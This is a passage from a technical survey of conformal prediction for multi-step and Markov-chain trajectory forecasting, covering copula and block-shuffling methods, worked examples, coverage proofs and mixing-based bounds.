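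A third method models how the errors at different steps are related. Sun and Yu (2022), in *Copula Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, use a copula, a function that gives the probability that several variables all stay below chosen quantiles. They divide the calibration data in two. They use the first part to convert each error into a rank between 0 and 1 among the errors at its step. They use the second to find the cutoffs, one per step, with the smallest sum that keeps a fraction 1 − α of its sequences below all the cutoffs. For six steps at 90%, splitting α equally puts every cutoff at 0.983. Independent errors would also allow 0.983, and perfectly dependent errors 0.900, so the method improves on splitting α only when errors occur together.

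The regions can be much smaller than those from α-splitting. In forecasts of vehicle positions over three seconds, their average area was 127, compared with 397 for α-splitting. Coverage was also lower, at 90.2% compared with 98.8%, but still above the 90% target. In the COVID-19 data, with only 100 calibration series, coverage fell below the target in one of three trials.

Sun and Yu present a theorem that the method's coverage reaches 1 − α in finite samples, but the theorem cannot hold for cutoffs optimised in this way. Suppose the second part has nine sequences, α is 0.1, and the errors at six steps are independent. The cutoffs must then enclose all nine sequences, and the smallest that do so lie just above the largest rank at each step. If the first part is large, a tenth sequence stays below any one cutoff with probability about 0.9, but below all six with probability only about 0.9⁶,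 or 53%. The problem shrinks as the second part grows. Choosing the relative sizes of the cutoffs on other data and calibrating only a single multiplier would restore the rank argument.

*TRACE-CRC* (Rezaei, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on simulated radio channels between a transmitter and a moving user. A model predicted 20 future measurements of each channel from 10 past ones. The comparison used 300 trajectories for calibration and 700 for testing, with a 90% target. The radius in the table is the average distance allowed between a prediction and the true measurement.

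| Method | Coverage of whole trajectory | Average radius |
|---|---|---|
| Each step separately, no correction | 0.710 | 10.7 |
| α split over steps | 0.968 | 20.0 |
| Largest error, same radius at every step | 0.882 | 19.5 |
| Copula | 0.892 | 14.9 |
| TRACE-CRC | 0.933 | 13.6 |

The largest-error method's coverage of 0.882 is consistent with its guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration sets. All five runs used the same data split, and with 300 calibration trajectories, the coverage from a single split has a standard deviation of almost two percentage points.

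Rezaei and colleagues' TRACE-CRC scales errors by step and uses separate thresholds for trajectories that look easy or hard to predict. It then tests multipliers for the radius on 230 of the calibration trajectories. This supports the stronger guarantee that, with 90% confidence over the calibration data, the chosen rule fails for at most 10% of new trajectories. Most of the reduction in set size came from scaling. A version with neither scaling nor separate thresholds had an average radius of 24.4, and scaling alone reduced it to 15.8.

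### Why products of sets contain impossible sequences

For state sequences, methods of this kind give a set of states for each step. They don't check whether one state can follow another, so the combined forecast can contain impossible sequences, as in the earlier example of monthly sets for a country at war.

The forecaster can delete impossible sequences without losing coverage, provided that they are truly impossible and not merely absent from the data. The remaining set can still be larger than necessary. For example, consider six-month forecasts at 90% for a country at war, made with the correct model. The worst-step rule applies a single probability threshold to all the monthly states, and the only possible state it excludes is escalation in month three. Its monthly sets allow 1,536 combinations, of which 48 can occur, and it covers 91%. The highest-probability set contains only 33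 trajectories, while splitting α across the months keeps all 64 possible trajectories.

The 48 trajectories are also poorly chosen. They include 4, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, which has a probability of 0.0009, but leave out 3, 4, 2, 4, 1, 1, which is the tenth most probable at 0.020. So when a model can give probabilities for whole trajectories, it is better to score the trajectories directly.

### Allowing a few missed steps

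Prediction sets that cover every step become large at long horizons, and some users can tolerate an occasional miss. Wolf and Wunderli (2015) proposed a looser guarantee, which *Joint Prediction Regions for time-series models* explains and tests. The guarantee limits the probability of missing k or more of the h steps to α, so at least h − k + 1 steps are covered with probability at least 1 − α. Setting k = 1 gives ordinary joint coverage, and k = 2 allows one miss.

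Their method, which is for a single numerical series, simulates many artificial series from a fitted model or by resampling the data. It forecasts each one, divides every forecast error by its standard error, and takes the kth largest of these standardised errors. The 1 − α quantile of these kth largest errors across the simulated series sets the width of the intervals at all steps. The guarantee is asymptotic because it relies on the simulated errors becoming more like the real ones as the history grows. A forecaster with many independent sequences can get a finite-sample version by using the kth largest step error as the score in split conformal prediction.

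The earlier monthly sets for a country at war, which leave out escalation from month two onwards, cover the whole trajectory only 59% of the time. They miss at most one month 93% of the time, so they meet a 90% guarantee with k = 2. But the missed month is always one with a new outbreak of violence, which may be what the user most needs to anticipate. The looser guarantee suits cases where errors at different steps and in different states are about equally harmful.

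### An early method for hidden states

Basarkar and colleagues cite an early application to discrete sequences, *Hidden Markov Models with Confidence* by Cherubin and Nouretdinov (2016). In a hidden Markov model, the states form a Markov chain that nobody observes directly, and each state produces a measurement. The method lists the state sequences that could have produced a new series of measurements, so it reconstructs states instead of forecasting them. The training data contain both the measurements and the true states.

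The method pools all pairs of measurements and states from the training sequences. For each new measurement, it uses conformal prediction to find a set of plausible states, with a score based on the distance to the nearest training measurement. Each set has an error rate of α/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of measurements in the new series. The method then lists every combination of states from these sets, ranked by probability under the estimated initial and transition probabilities. The list contains the true sequence with probability at least 1 − α.

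The proof assumes that the new pair is exchangeable with the pooled training pairs. Independent sequences do not guarantee this, because neighbouring states within a sequence depend on each other. A weaker condition would be enough if the method compared each measurement only with training measurements from the same state, because under a hidden Markov model these are independent draws from one distribution.

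In simulations, error rates were generally at or below the chosen levels of 1%, 5% and 10%. Cherubin and Nouretdinov compared their lists with equally long lists from the list Viterbi algorithm, which used a model that assumed normally distributed measurements. The Viterbi lists were slightly more accurate when this assumption was true and much less accurate when it was false. The conformal method uses transition probabilities only to rank sequences, so its list can contain impossible ones. The entire list is also empty if any one set of states is empty.

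### Different lengths and different populations

Histories of different lengths cause no difficulty in principle, because the history is part of the exchangeable unit. Stankevičiūtė and colleagues used blood-count records with between 3 and 47 observations, and always forecast the next two.

A trajectory's minus log probability grows with each step, by an average of 0.65 bits per month in the conflict chain. If calibration records with 6-month and 12-month futures share a threshold, the longer trajectories exceed it more often, so coverage is too high at six months and too low at twelve. The forecaster can calibrate each horizon separately or score only the first h steps of every record. If patients leave the data because they die or recover, discarding their records limits the guarantee to patients like those who stayed. Adding "ended" as a state keeps the patients who left in the calibration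 data.

Extending a forecast beyond the calibrated horizon can also reduce coverage. Sun and Yu used a seven-day COVID-19 model twice to forecast 14 days. Coverage was 88.2% when they kept the copula from the first week and 90.1% when they re-estimated it for the second. Windows cut from one long series are not independent records, so a guarantee for a single sequence needs a different argument, based on exchangeable blocks.

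*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* calls the need for many similar, independent trajectories restrictive. Suppose 80% of a hospital's patients have a mild form of a disease and 20% have a severe form. If the prediction sets cover 98% of mild cases and 58% of severe ones, their average coverage is 90%. At another hospital, where half the patients have the severe form, the same rule for constructing sets gives 78% coverage. Separate thresholds for the two forms would protect against a change in their proportions, but not against a change in how either form develops. Rezaei and colleagues similarly warn that signal quality, user movement or obstruction may change in radio channels after calibration.

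Events that affect many cases at once are harder to handle. In the COVID-19 experiment by Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, all the series covered the same dates, so calibration used outcomes from the same days that the model forecast in the test districts. A real-time forecaster has to calibrate on earlier periods. A new wave of infection or a national lockdown could then change all the new trajectories together, and adding more districts from the earlier period would not help.

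## Theory: an exact guarantee from one observed Markov chain

A forecaster with only one history has no other cases to calibrate on. The individual steps of that history cannot replace them, because in a process with memory, some orderings of the same states are far more probable than others. But some reorderings leave the probability unchanged, and these are enough to restore the rank argument.

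### Partial exchangeability

The probability of a sequence from a Markov chain is the probability of its first state multiplied by one factor for every transition. If nᵢⱼ is the number of moves from state i to state j, the result is

P(first state) × ∏ Pᵢⱼ^nᵢⱼ.

The order of the transition probabilities does not change their product, so two sequences with the same first state and the same transition counts are equally probable, whatever the transition matrix is. A process with this property is called partially exchangeable.

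*Extending Conformal Prediction to Hidden Markov Models with Exact Validity* (Nettasinghe, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the property with the sequences 115117 and 111517. Both start in state 1 and move twice from 1 to 1 and once each from 1 to 5, 5 to 1 and 1 to 7. The only other sequence with the same start and transition counts is 151117, and a Markov chain gives all three the same probability.

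*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves that a recurrent process, which is certain to keep returning to its starting state, is partially exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. Such a mixture behaves as if someone had drawn a transition matrix at random and then run a chain with it. The theorem extends Bruno de Finetti's earlier result that an infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent draws.

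Nettasinghe and colleagues base their method on this theorem, but they need only its easier half, that Markov chains and their mixtures are partially exchangeable. According to *Predictive Characterization of Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2014), this half holds in general, and only the converse requires recurrence. The guarantee therefore also covers chains with a state that they never leave, such as death. *Proof of the Diaconis–Freedman Conjecture on partially-exchangeable processes* (Halberstam and Hutchcroft, 2024) gives a sequence for which the converse fails: 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and so on. It is partially exchangeable because no other sequence has the same start and transition counts. It is not a mixture of Markov chains because it repeats each number exactly once before moving on, which requires memory.

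### Blocks that can change places

To find reorderings that preserve the counts, the forecaster chooses a state i and cuts the sequence just before each visit to it. An i-block is a stretch that starts in i and ends just before the next i. Nettasinghe and colleagues cut one example at state 1:

752 | 178 | 16635 | 1342 | 1

The three complete blocks in the middle can go in any order. Each starts with a 1 and is followed by a 1, so reordering them preserves every transition, including those back to state 1. The opening piece 752 has to stay at the front and the last 1 at the end. This gives 3! = 6 equally probable sequences.

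The sequence 115117 consists of the complete 1-blocks 1, 15 and 1, followed by an unfinished piece, 17. Swapping the second and third blocks gives 111517. The unfinished piece must stay at the end, because moving it forward would create a transition from 7 to 1, which does not occur in the original sequence.

The blocks between returns to state i are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This holds because what a Markov chain does after returning to i does not depend on what it did before. Single steps are not generally exchangeable.

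### The algorithm

Nettasinghe and colleagues designed their algorithm for hidden Markov models. Basarkar and colleagues adapted it to chains whose states are observed directly, and this version is simpler. It tests every candidate trajectory of length h in turn:

1. Append the candidate to the history, which gives an extended sequence of T + h states.
2. Estimate the transition matrix from the whole extended sequence. Call the estimate P̂.
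3. Cut the extended sequence into i-blocks, where i is the candidate's last state.
4. Shuffle the complete blocks in every possible way, keeping the opening piece and the last i in place.
5. Give each arrangement a nonconformity score based on its last h + 1 states:

S = 1 − (1/h) Σₖ P̂(state at step T + k, given the state at step T), where k runs from 1 to h.

6. Let p be the fraction of arrangements that score at least as high as the original, unshuffled one. Keep the candidate if p is greater than α.

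Every arrangement has the same transition counts, so P̂ is the same for all of them. This is why the forecaster appends the candidate before estimating P̂. If the forecaster estimated P̂ from the first T states only, the shuffles' scores would depend on which arrangement was the real one, and the proof below would fail. A matrix estimated from separate data avoids this problem. Nettasinghe and colleagues point out that the forecaster can then skip step 2 and use the algorithm to calibrate an existing model, including a neural network.

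Cutting at the last state keeps the unfinished piece at the end, which cannot be moved, as short as possible. Cutting at any other state would make this piece longer, and it might then contain the whole candidate. In that case, every arrangement would end the same way and have the same score, so comparing the scores would be uninformative.

In the hidden Markov version, the forecaster knows both the states and the measurements for the first T steps, but only the measurements for the next h. Each candidate is a possible sequence of the h hidden states. The pairs of state and measurement form a Markov chain, so the algorithm cuts the sequence of pairs into blocks at each occurrence of its last pair, then shuffles the blocks, keeping each measurement with its state. It also estimates how often each state produces each measurement. The score uses the probability of each hidden state given the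 state at time T and the new measurements up to that step.

Each pair of state and measurement recurs less often than each state. With three states, three measurements and 180 steps, each pair would occur about 20 times if all pairs were equally common, while each state would occur 60 times. In a hidden Markov model, each measurement depends only on the current state, so cutting at the hidden state alone and keeping the measurements attached would also preserve the probability and would give more blocks to compare. Cutting at pairs is necessary only if the pairs form a more general Markov chain.

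### The theorem and its proof

Nettasinghe and colleagues prove that the coverage of the resulting set satisfies

1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/|Π|,

where |Π| is the number of shuffles for the true trajectory. The result holds for a history of any length, without knowledge of the transition matrix.

As in ordinary conformal prediction, coverage depends only on the test of the true trajectory. When the forecaster appends that trajectory, the extended sequence is the process's actual path over T + h steps. The proof then has four steps.

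The first step is to list the N arrangements that shuffling the blocks can produce. Shuffling any arrangement on the list gives another on the list, so the forecaster would have obtained the same list if a different one had occurred. The last state is also the same in every arrangement, so the rule for choosing i leads to the same cuts.

Under partial exchangeability, all N arrangements have the same probability, so given the list, the real sequence is equally likely to be any of them.

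Each arrangement's score depends only on the arrangement itself and on P̂, which is the same for every arrangement in the list. The ranking of the scores therefore does not depend on which arrangement is real.

Finally, the algorithm rejects an arrangement only if at most αN of the scores are at least as high as its own. At most αN arrangements can meet this condition, so the algorithm rejects the real one with probability at most α. This bound holds for every possible list, so it also holds on average.

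If all N scores differ, the algorithm rejects exactly αN arrangements, rounded down, which gives the upper limit on coverage. With 24 arrangements and α = 0.2, it rejects the four with the highest scores, so coverage is 20/24, or 83.3%. The upper limit is 0.8 + 1/24, or 84.2%.

The published proof assumes that no two scores are equal, but ties are common in practice because many shuffles leave the last h + 1 states unchanged. The lower limit still holds with ties, because step 6 counts tied scores in full, which can only raise p and make the algorithm keep more candidates. The upper limit no longer holds, as the example in the next subsection shows.

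The proof does not depend on the form of the score. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) makes this point about conformal prediction in general, which it describes as a permutation test for each candidate. A permutation test is valid for any statistic, even one that depends on the order of the data, as long as the data have the required symmetry. The algorithm can therefore calculate a score from only the last h + 1 states.

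The idea of replacing exchangeability with a weaker symmetry also predates this algorithm. *Well-Calibrated Predictions from Online Compression Models* (Vovk, 2003) proved that conformal prediction is valid for a broad class of models that reduce the data to a summary and specify only how probable each data set is given that summary. A review, *Conformal Prediction* (2020), lists the Markov model as one of these. The natural summary for the Markov model is the first state and the transition counts, and all sequences with the same summary are equally probable.

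### A case worked by hand

Suppose the history of a process with two states, A and B, is ABAABA, the horizon is two steps and the target coverage is 80%. The four candidates are AA, AB, BA and BB.

For candidate AA, the extended sequence is ABAABAAA. It contains five moves out of A, three to A and two to B. Both moves out of B lead to A. The estimated probabilities are therefore 0.6 for A to A, 0.4 for A to B and 1 for B to A. The score also requires two-step probabilities. From A, the chain is back in A after two steps with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.76. From B, it is in A after two steps with probability 1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

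The candidate ends in A, so the algorithm cuts at A:

AB | A | AB | A | A | A

The last A stays in place. The other five blocks, two of AB and three of A, have ten distinct arrangements. Only the last three states affect the score, and they can take three forms:

| Last three states | Arrangements | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, A | 4 | 1 − (0.4 + 0.76)/2 = 0.42 |
| A, A, A | 3 | 1 − (0.6 + 0.76)/2 = 0.32 |
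| B, A, A | 3 | 1 − (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.20 |

The original sequence ends in A, A, A and scores 0.32. Seven of the ten arrangements score at least as high, so p = 0.7 and the algorithm keeps AA. There are 5! = 120 shuffles, and each distinct arrangement results from 12 of them, so counting shuffles instead of arrangements gives the same p.

The same procedure for all four candidates gives the following results, with the immovable pieces in brackets:

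| Candidate | Blocks | Distinct arrangements | Score | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA | AB, A, AB, AB, (A) | 4 | 0.22 | 4/4 = 1 |
| AA | AB, A, AB, A, A, (A) | 10 | 0.32 | 7/10 = 0.70 |
| AB | (A), BAA, BAA, (B) | 1 | 0.68 | 1/1 = 1 |
| BB | (A), BAA, BA, B, (B) | 6 | 0.41 | 4/6 ≈ 0.67 |

Every p is above 0.2, so the 80% set contains all four candidates. The algorithm would start excluding candidates only if the target fell to about 33%. Candidate AB has the highest score, making it the least typical of the four, but its p is 1 because its two movable blocks are identical, which leaves no other arrangement to compare it with. The history has no transition from B to B, but appending candidate BB adds one, and the algorithm keeps this candidate too.

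The smallest possible p is 1/N, which occurs when the original arrangement alone has the highest score. The algorithm can therefore exclude a candidate only if the candidate has at least 1/α distinct arrangements, which is 5 for an 80% set and 20 for a 95% set. Even this may not be enough if several arrangements tie for the highest score. For candidate AA, four of the ten tie, so p would have been at least 0.4 whichever of the ten had occurred. The number of blocks depends on how often the history visits the candidate's last state, so candidates that end in a rare state are the hardest to exclude. If the history never leaves one state, there are almost no comparisons for candidates that end in any other state.

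The case of BB also contradicts the theorem's upper limit on coverage, which would be 0.8 + 1/6, or 96.7%, with six shuffles. Two of the six arrangements tie for the highest score, so no p-value is below 1/3. If the real sequence is any of these six, the 80% set is certain to contain the true trajectory.

Basarkar and colleagues remove this excess by breaking ties at random. For each candidate, they draw a number u between 0 and 1, count higher scores in full and give tied scores the weight u. Coverage is exactly 1 − α if the calculation includes every shuffle. In the example, p for AB becomes u, so the algorithm drops AB 20% of the time, regardless of the evidence for it. It always keeps the other three candidates, because their values of p cannot fall to 0.2. For a candidate with only one arrangement, random tie-breaking resembles a rule that Basarkar and colleagues themselves reject for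 highest-probability sets, under which chance decides whether the forecast contains everything or nothing. Counting ties in full seems preferable when a user must rely on one particular set.

### More comparisons from the same record

Shuffling i-blocks does not produce every sequence with the same start and transition counts. For candidate AB, the extended sequence ABAABAAB has three runs of A, with lengths 1, 2 and 2, each followed by a single B. Any three run lengths that add up to five give the same counts, so there are six equally probable sequences, but cutting at B and shuffling the blocks produces only one of them. If the forecaster compared AB with all six, three would score at least as high as the original, and p would fall from 1 to 0.5.

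The proof also works for this larger list. Finding the list's members is harder than shuffling blocks, but the problem is well studied. If every observed transition is drawn as an arrow between two states, each sequence on the list is a path that follows every arrow exactly once, known as an Eulerian path. Such a path enters and leaves each state equally often, except at its two ends, so the start and the counts determine the last state. Halberstam and Hutchcroft use a known correspondence between these paths and tree-shaped networks, for which random sampling methods exist. They also report that sampling algorithms from research on partially exchangeable sequences form part of BLAST, a widely used program for comparing DNA and RNA sequences. For short histories with few blocks, the larger list could allow some candidates to be excluded when shuffling blocks would exclude none.

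### What the guarantee assumes

Basarkar and colleagues describe their approach as "robust to model misspecification", which is true of the estimated transition matrix P̂. Coverage is still at least 1 − α if P̂ is far from the true matrix, or if the forecaster replaces it with an arbitrary fixed matrix. A poor matrix only makes the sets larger. But the proof requires the shuffled sequences to be equally probable, which holds only if the process is a Markov chain of known order with transition probabilities that are constant over time, or a mixture of such chains.

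A change in the transition probabilities breaks the symmetry. Suppose the monthly chance of an outbreak of violence is 2% in the first half of a record and 20% in the second. If we take one peaceful month from each half, and exactly one of them is followed by an outbreak, it is 0.98 × 0.20 / (0.02 × 0.80) ≈ 12 times as likely to be the later month. Shuffling treats the two cases as equally probable, so the algorithm compares recent events with too many quiet months from the early period. If the change comes at the end of the record, there are no data on the process being forecast, so reordering the past cannot help.

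The order of the chain matters in the same way. If the next state depends on the last two states, the forecaster can treat each pair of successive states as one state and apply the algorithm to the pairs. The four conflict states are already such pairs, so a first-order chain on them is a second-order chain on violence and its absence. Looking back one more month would require eight states, and each would recur less often, leaving fewer blocks and fewer exclusions. The forecaster can handle seasonal patterns similarly by including the calendar month in the state, but each state can then recur at most once a year.

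The guarantee may also not hold if the chance of leaving a state depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose that wars become harder to end the longer they last. For a candidate that ends in war, the algorithm cuts the record at every month of war, and shuffling the pieces can turn a six-month war and a two-month war into two four-month wars. The original and shuffled histories are then not equally probable. For a candidate that ends in peace, the algorithm cuts at months of peace, which leaves every war intact. That comparison would remain valid as long as the chance of peace ending did not depend on how long it had lasted. For the guarantee as a whole to hold, the future must be independent of the past given any state in which the true trajectory might end.

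Coverage is also marginal, meaning that it holds on average over current states and may be above the target for some and below it for others. This is because the shuffles change the state at time T, so a country that has just had its first month of violence is compared with arrangements in which it was at peace or at war. A forecaster can correct this by comparing the candidate only with arrangements that have the observed state at time T, which are still equally probable. Coverage then meets the target for each current state separately, but with fewer arrangements to compare, it is harder to exclude candidate sequences. This restriction is advisable if users ask for forecasts only at certain moments, such as after an outbreak, because the original guarantee assumes that the time of the forecast does not depend on what has happened.

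### Using a sample of the shuffles

A long history has too many shuffles to list. For example, 200 months from the conflict chain plus a six-month candidate that ends in peace give about 128 movable blocks, and the last seven positions alone can be filled in about 480 trillion ways.

The guarantee can fail if the shuffles are chosen arbitrarily. Suppose there are three blocks and the forecaster compares each sequence only with the one obtained by moving its first block to the end. Repeating this move takes the sequence through three arrangements and back to the start. If their scores are 3, 2 and 1 in that order, each of the first two scores higher than the next. At α = 0.5 the algorithm rejects both, so it misses the truth two thirds of the time instead of half. The proof avoids this by requiring Π to be a group, meaning that doing two of its shuffles in succession, or reversing one, always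 gives another shuffle in Π.

In their experiments, Nettasinghe and colleagues use one shuffle for each way of filling the last h + 1 positions. This selection is valid even though it need not be a group, because the score depends only on the last h + 1 states and each way of filling those positions corresponds to the same number of full shuffles. The value of p is therefore the same as if the algorithm had used every full shuffle.

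When there are more than n possible shuffles, Basarkar and colleagues instead draw n of them at random, without replacement. The sample may not include the original arrangement, which makes coverage slightly too low. If there are very many arrangements and no ties, the number of sampled scores above the original is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n. The algorithm rejects the true trajectory when this number is at most αn, which happens with probability (αn + 1)/(n + 1) if αn is a whole number. For an 80% set, coverage is 79.2% with 100 shuffles and 79.9% with 1,000. The guarantee is therefore no longer exact, although the error would be hard to detect in simulations of 500 sequences like theirs.

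The remedy is to count the original arrangement as one of n + 1:

p = (1 + number of sampled scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

A lemma in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) justifies this by showing that if the original order is equally likely to be any permutation, then that order and any number of independent random shuffles of it are exchangeable. Apart from ties, the original is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the n + 1 scores, and the usual argument applies. At least 1/α − 1 shuffles are needed to exclude anything, and using more makes p depend less on chance.

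For this score, the forecaster can often avoid sampling. In the conflict chain, each state has two possible predecessors, so only 2⁶ = 64 endings can lead to a given last state over six months. The fraction of arrangements with a given ending can be calculated from the probabilities of drawing blocks without replacement. In the case worked by hand, the last movable block is AB with probability 2/5, which matches the four arrangements out of ten that end in A, B, A. Adding up the fractions for all endings that score at least as high as the original gives p exactly.

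### The published score ignores the path

The upper limit on coverage does not by itself imply that sets become smaller as the history grows, although Nettasinghe and colleagues draw that conclusion from it. A rule that keeps each candidate at random with probability 1 − α also has the right coverage for any history length, and its sets never shrink. Shafer and Vovk also warn that conformal prediction can be very inefficient in some online compression models. Set size depends on the number of comparisons and on how well the score separates probable trajectories from improbable ones.

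The published score averages the probabilities of the separate steps and doesn't consider whether they fit together. For the conflict chain over three months from war, using the true matrix, it ranks the eight possible trajectories as follows:

| Rank by score | Trajectory | Average probability per step | Probability of the trajectory | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 0.556 | 0.376 | 0.376 |
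| 2 | 3, 3, 4 | 0.479 | 0.145 | 0.521 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 1 | 0.405 | 0.131 | 0.652 |
| 4 | 3, 4, 2 | 0.337 | 0.070 | 0.722 |
| 5 | 4, 2, 3 | 0.266 | 0.048 | 0.770 |
| 6 | 4, 1, 1 | 0.251 | 0.162 | 0.933 |
| 7 | 4, 2, 4 | 0.189 | 0.048 | 0.981 |
| 8 | 4, 1, 2 | 0.183 | 0.019 | 1.000 |

The trajectory 4, 1, 1, in which the war ends at once and peace follows, is the second most probable but ranks only sixth by this score. It ranks below 4, 2, 3, which is less than a third as probable but ends in war, the most likely state for month three. A forecaster who added trajectories in this order would need six to reach 80%, instead of the four needed when adding them in order of probability. Over six months starting from war, the sequence 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 has the best possible score because it contains the most likely state for each month, even though the sequence itself is impossible.

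Nettasinghe and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest scores based on the joint probability of several successive states, which they expect to give smaller sets when the states depend strongly on one another. The guarantee holds for any score, so the forecaster can even use the probability of the entire trajectory under P̂. In the case worked by hand, this lowers p for candidate AA from 0.7 to 0.3 and leaves the other three values unchanged. A 70% set would then exclude AA, but an 80% set would still contain all four candidates, because a better score can't make up for having too few arrangements.

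### The cost of testing every candidate

The algorithm repeats all its steps for each of the mʰ possible trajectories. In the hidden version, scoring each candidate takes a number of operations proportional to |Π| × h × m². The observed version needs less computation because the forecaster can calculate the probabilities for one to h steps ahead once per candidate, then look them up for every shuffle.

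Deleting impossible candidates in advance leaves only 64 tests for six months of the conflict chain. With 1,000 shuffles per test and six probabilities per score, the observed version requires 384,000 look-ups. The number of possible candidates grows to 4,096 at twelve months, which is still manageable, and to 69 billion at 36 months.

The search methods for highest-probability sets and split conformal sets do not directly solve this problem, because they rely on one fixed model and one threshold. In the block algorithm, each candidate has its own estimated matrix, blocks and comparisons. A candidate with an improbable beginning may still have a high p if it ends in a state that rarely appears in the history, so the forecaster must test the complete trajectory before rejecting it.

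## Theory: approximate guarantees and what cannot be guaranteed

The guarantee from shuffled i-blocks is exact only for a Markov chain of known order with constant transition probabilities, and the algorithm must test each candidate trajectory separately. A forecaster who doubts these assumptions, or lacks the computing power, can apply split conformal prediction to a single record as if its months were exchangeable. Coverage may then miss the target by an amount that depends on how quickly dependence on past states fades.

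### How fast a process forgets

Mixing is the gradual loss of this memory. To measure it for a Markov chain, we start the chain in a given state and compare the distribution of its state t steps later with its long-run distribution. The total variation distance between the two distributions is their largest difference in probability for any set of states. The mixing time, t_mix, is the first t at which this distance is at most 1/4 for every starting state.

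In the four-state conflict chain, the effect of war lasts longest. The distance is 0.72 one month after a month of war, then 0.44, 0.34 and 0.23 in the next three months, so the mixing time is four months. The score of an h-step trajectory depends on a window of states, made up of the current state and the h states after it. Two windows cannot be nearly independent while they overlap, so the mixing time for windows is h + 4 months, which is five months for one-month forecasts and ten for six-month forecasts.

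The β-mixing coefficient is a related measure that does not require a Markov chain. For a past and future separated by a given gap, it is the total variation distance between their joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent. In the conflict chain, it is 0.059 for a gap of six months and 0.008 for twelve.

### How much coverage dependence can cost

Zheng and Proutiere (2024), in *Conformal Predictions under Markovian Data*, analyse split conformal prediction with n calibration scores from one Markov chain. They show that dependence changes coverage by at most the order of

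√(t_mix ln n / n).

Thinning the data to every Kth score, with K of the order of t_mix ln n, leaves scores that are almost independent. This reduces the possible shortfall in coverage to the order of t_mix/(n ln n). But the smaller sample makes the threshold coarser, so coverage can now exceed the target by the order of t_mix ln n / n.

For one-month forecasts from 200 scores of the conflict chain, t_mix is 5, and the limits on the shortfall are 0.36 without thinning and 0.005 with it. These figures omit constants, so they show how the bounds scale but are not guarantees. If we include the constants, and assume that the model comes from separate data and the chain starts in its long-run distribution, the limits become 0.61 and 0.02. An 80% set without thinning is then guaranteed only 19% coverage. The formula for the best K gives about 19, which leaves ten scores, too few for a 95% set to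 exclude anything.

The large figure for unthinned data mostly reflects the method of proof. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, prove that for a stationary process and a fixed score, the shortfall is at most

τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)

for whichever gap τ makes this smallest. To see why, consider ten months and a gap of five. We can delete months 3 to 7, which leaves 1, 2, 8, 9, 10. We can also delete months 4 to 8 and swap the remaining pieces, which gives 9, 10, 1, 2, 3. If five months are enough to erase the memory of the process, both versions are a stretch of two months followed by an almost independent stretch of three, so they have nearly the same distribution. The score of month 10 is then about as likely to have any given rank as the score of month 3. The same comparison works for the other months. Deleting τ scores costs at most τ/(n + 1), and the remaining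 dependence costs at most 2β(τ).

The table gives the largest possible shortfall for one-month forecasts in the conflict chain, with all constants included.

| Method and analysis | 200 scores | 2,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| All scores, Zheng and Proutiere | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Thinned scores, Zheng and Proutiere | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| All scores, Barber and Pananjady | 0.075 | 0.011 |

Thinning still has the smallest proven shortfall in coverage, but the difference may be small in practice. Both versions had coverage close to the target when Zheng and Proutiere forecast an exchange rate and French electricity prices.

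These calculations use the true transition matrix, but a forecaster with a real record has to estimate how fast the process mixes. Zheng and Proutiere give a way to do this for finitely many states, but its error is larger when one of the states is rare. If the model and the calibration scores come from the same record, dependence between them adds terms to the bound.

Barber and Pananjady's upper bound on the coverage shortfall applies to any type of data, including state sequences. Their bound on excess coverage requires scores without ties, but discrete trajectories often produce ties. They also construct processes whose shortfall is within a constant factor of the upper bound, but this construction needs a very large number of possible data values, so the shortfall for a four-state process might be smaller.

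Lee and Matni (2024) write in *Single Trajectory Conformal Prediction* that, to their knowledge, an extra error term is unavoidable for dependent data without strong structural assumptions. The i-block method avoids this term by assuming a Markov chain.

### Whole trajectories from one record

To forecast h months at once, the forecaster can cut the record into consecutive blocks of h months and treat each block, with the state just before it, as one data point. A record of 200 months gives 33 six-month blocks. With a gap of two blocks, or twelve months, Barber and Pananjady's bound on the loss of coverage is 2/34 + 2 × 0.008, or about 0.07. An 80% set of six-month trajectories therefore has coverage of at least about 73%, even if the fixed model that scores the trajectories is wrong.

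Longer horizons leave very little data. At 36 months, the same record has only five blocks, so the possible shortfall is about 17 percentage points and a 90% set must include every trajectory.

*Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) also uses blocks and, like the i-block algorithm, first appends each candidate trajectory to the history. The method then rotates the blocks, moving those at one end of the sequence to the other, and compares the original sequence's score with the scores of all the rotations. A 198-month history and a six-month candidate give 34 rotations.

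Rotation preserves the order of events within each block but changes how the sequence begins and ends. For example, the conflict sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3 can be cut into blocks of two. Moving the first block to the end gives 2, 3, 4, 1, 2, 3, 1, 1, which contains an impossible move from war (3) to peace (1). The rotations are therefore not equally probable, so the rank argument is not exact.

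Chernozhukov and colleagues prove approximate validity under two conditions. The scores of the rotated sequences must represent the long-run distribution of scores, as they do in long records of mixing processes, and the estimated score must be close to an ideal score with a bounded probability density. State sequences have no such density, so the theorem does not cover them. However, if a fixed model scores only the final block, the method is split conformal prediction on blocks, and Barber and Pananjady's bound applies. In simulations of one-step numerical forecasts, Chernozhukov and colleagues found coverage close to 90% except when successive errors were very strongly correlated.

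### Overlapping windows and joint regions

Starting a window in every month of the 200-month record gives 194 complete six-month windows instead of 33, but neighbouring windows share five of their six future months.

He and Yang calculate the cost of this overlap for joint forecasts of numerical series. Their method gives more weight to past errors that occurred in circumstances similar to the present ones. Suppose that there is one such circumstance and the distribution of scores changes with it at a bounded rate. The coverage error is then at most a constant times

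n^(−1/3) + √(D/n),

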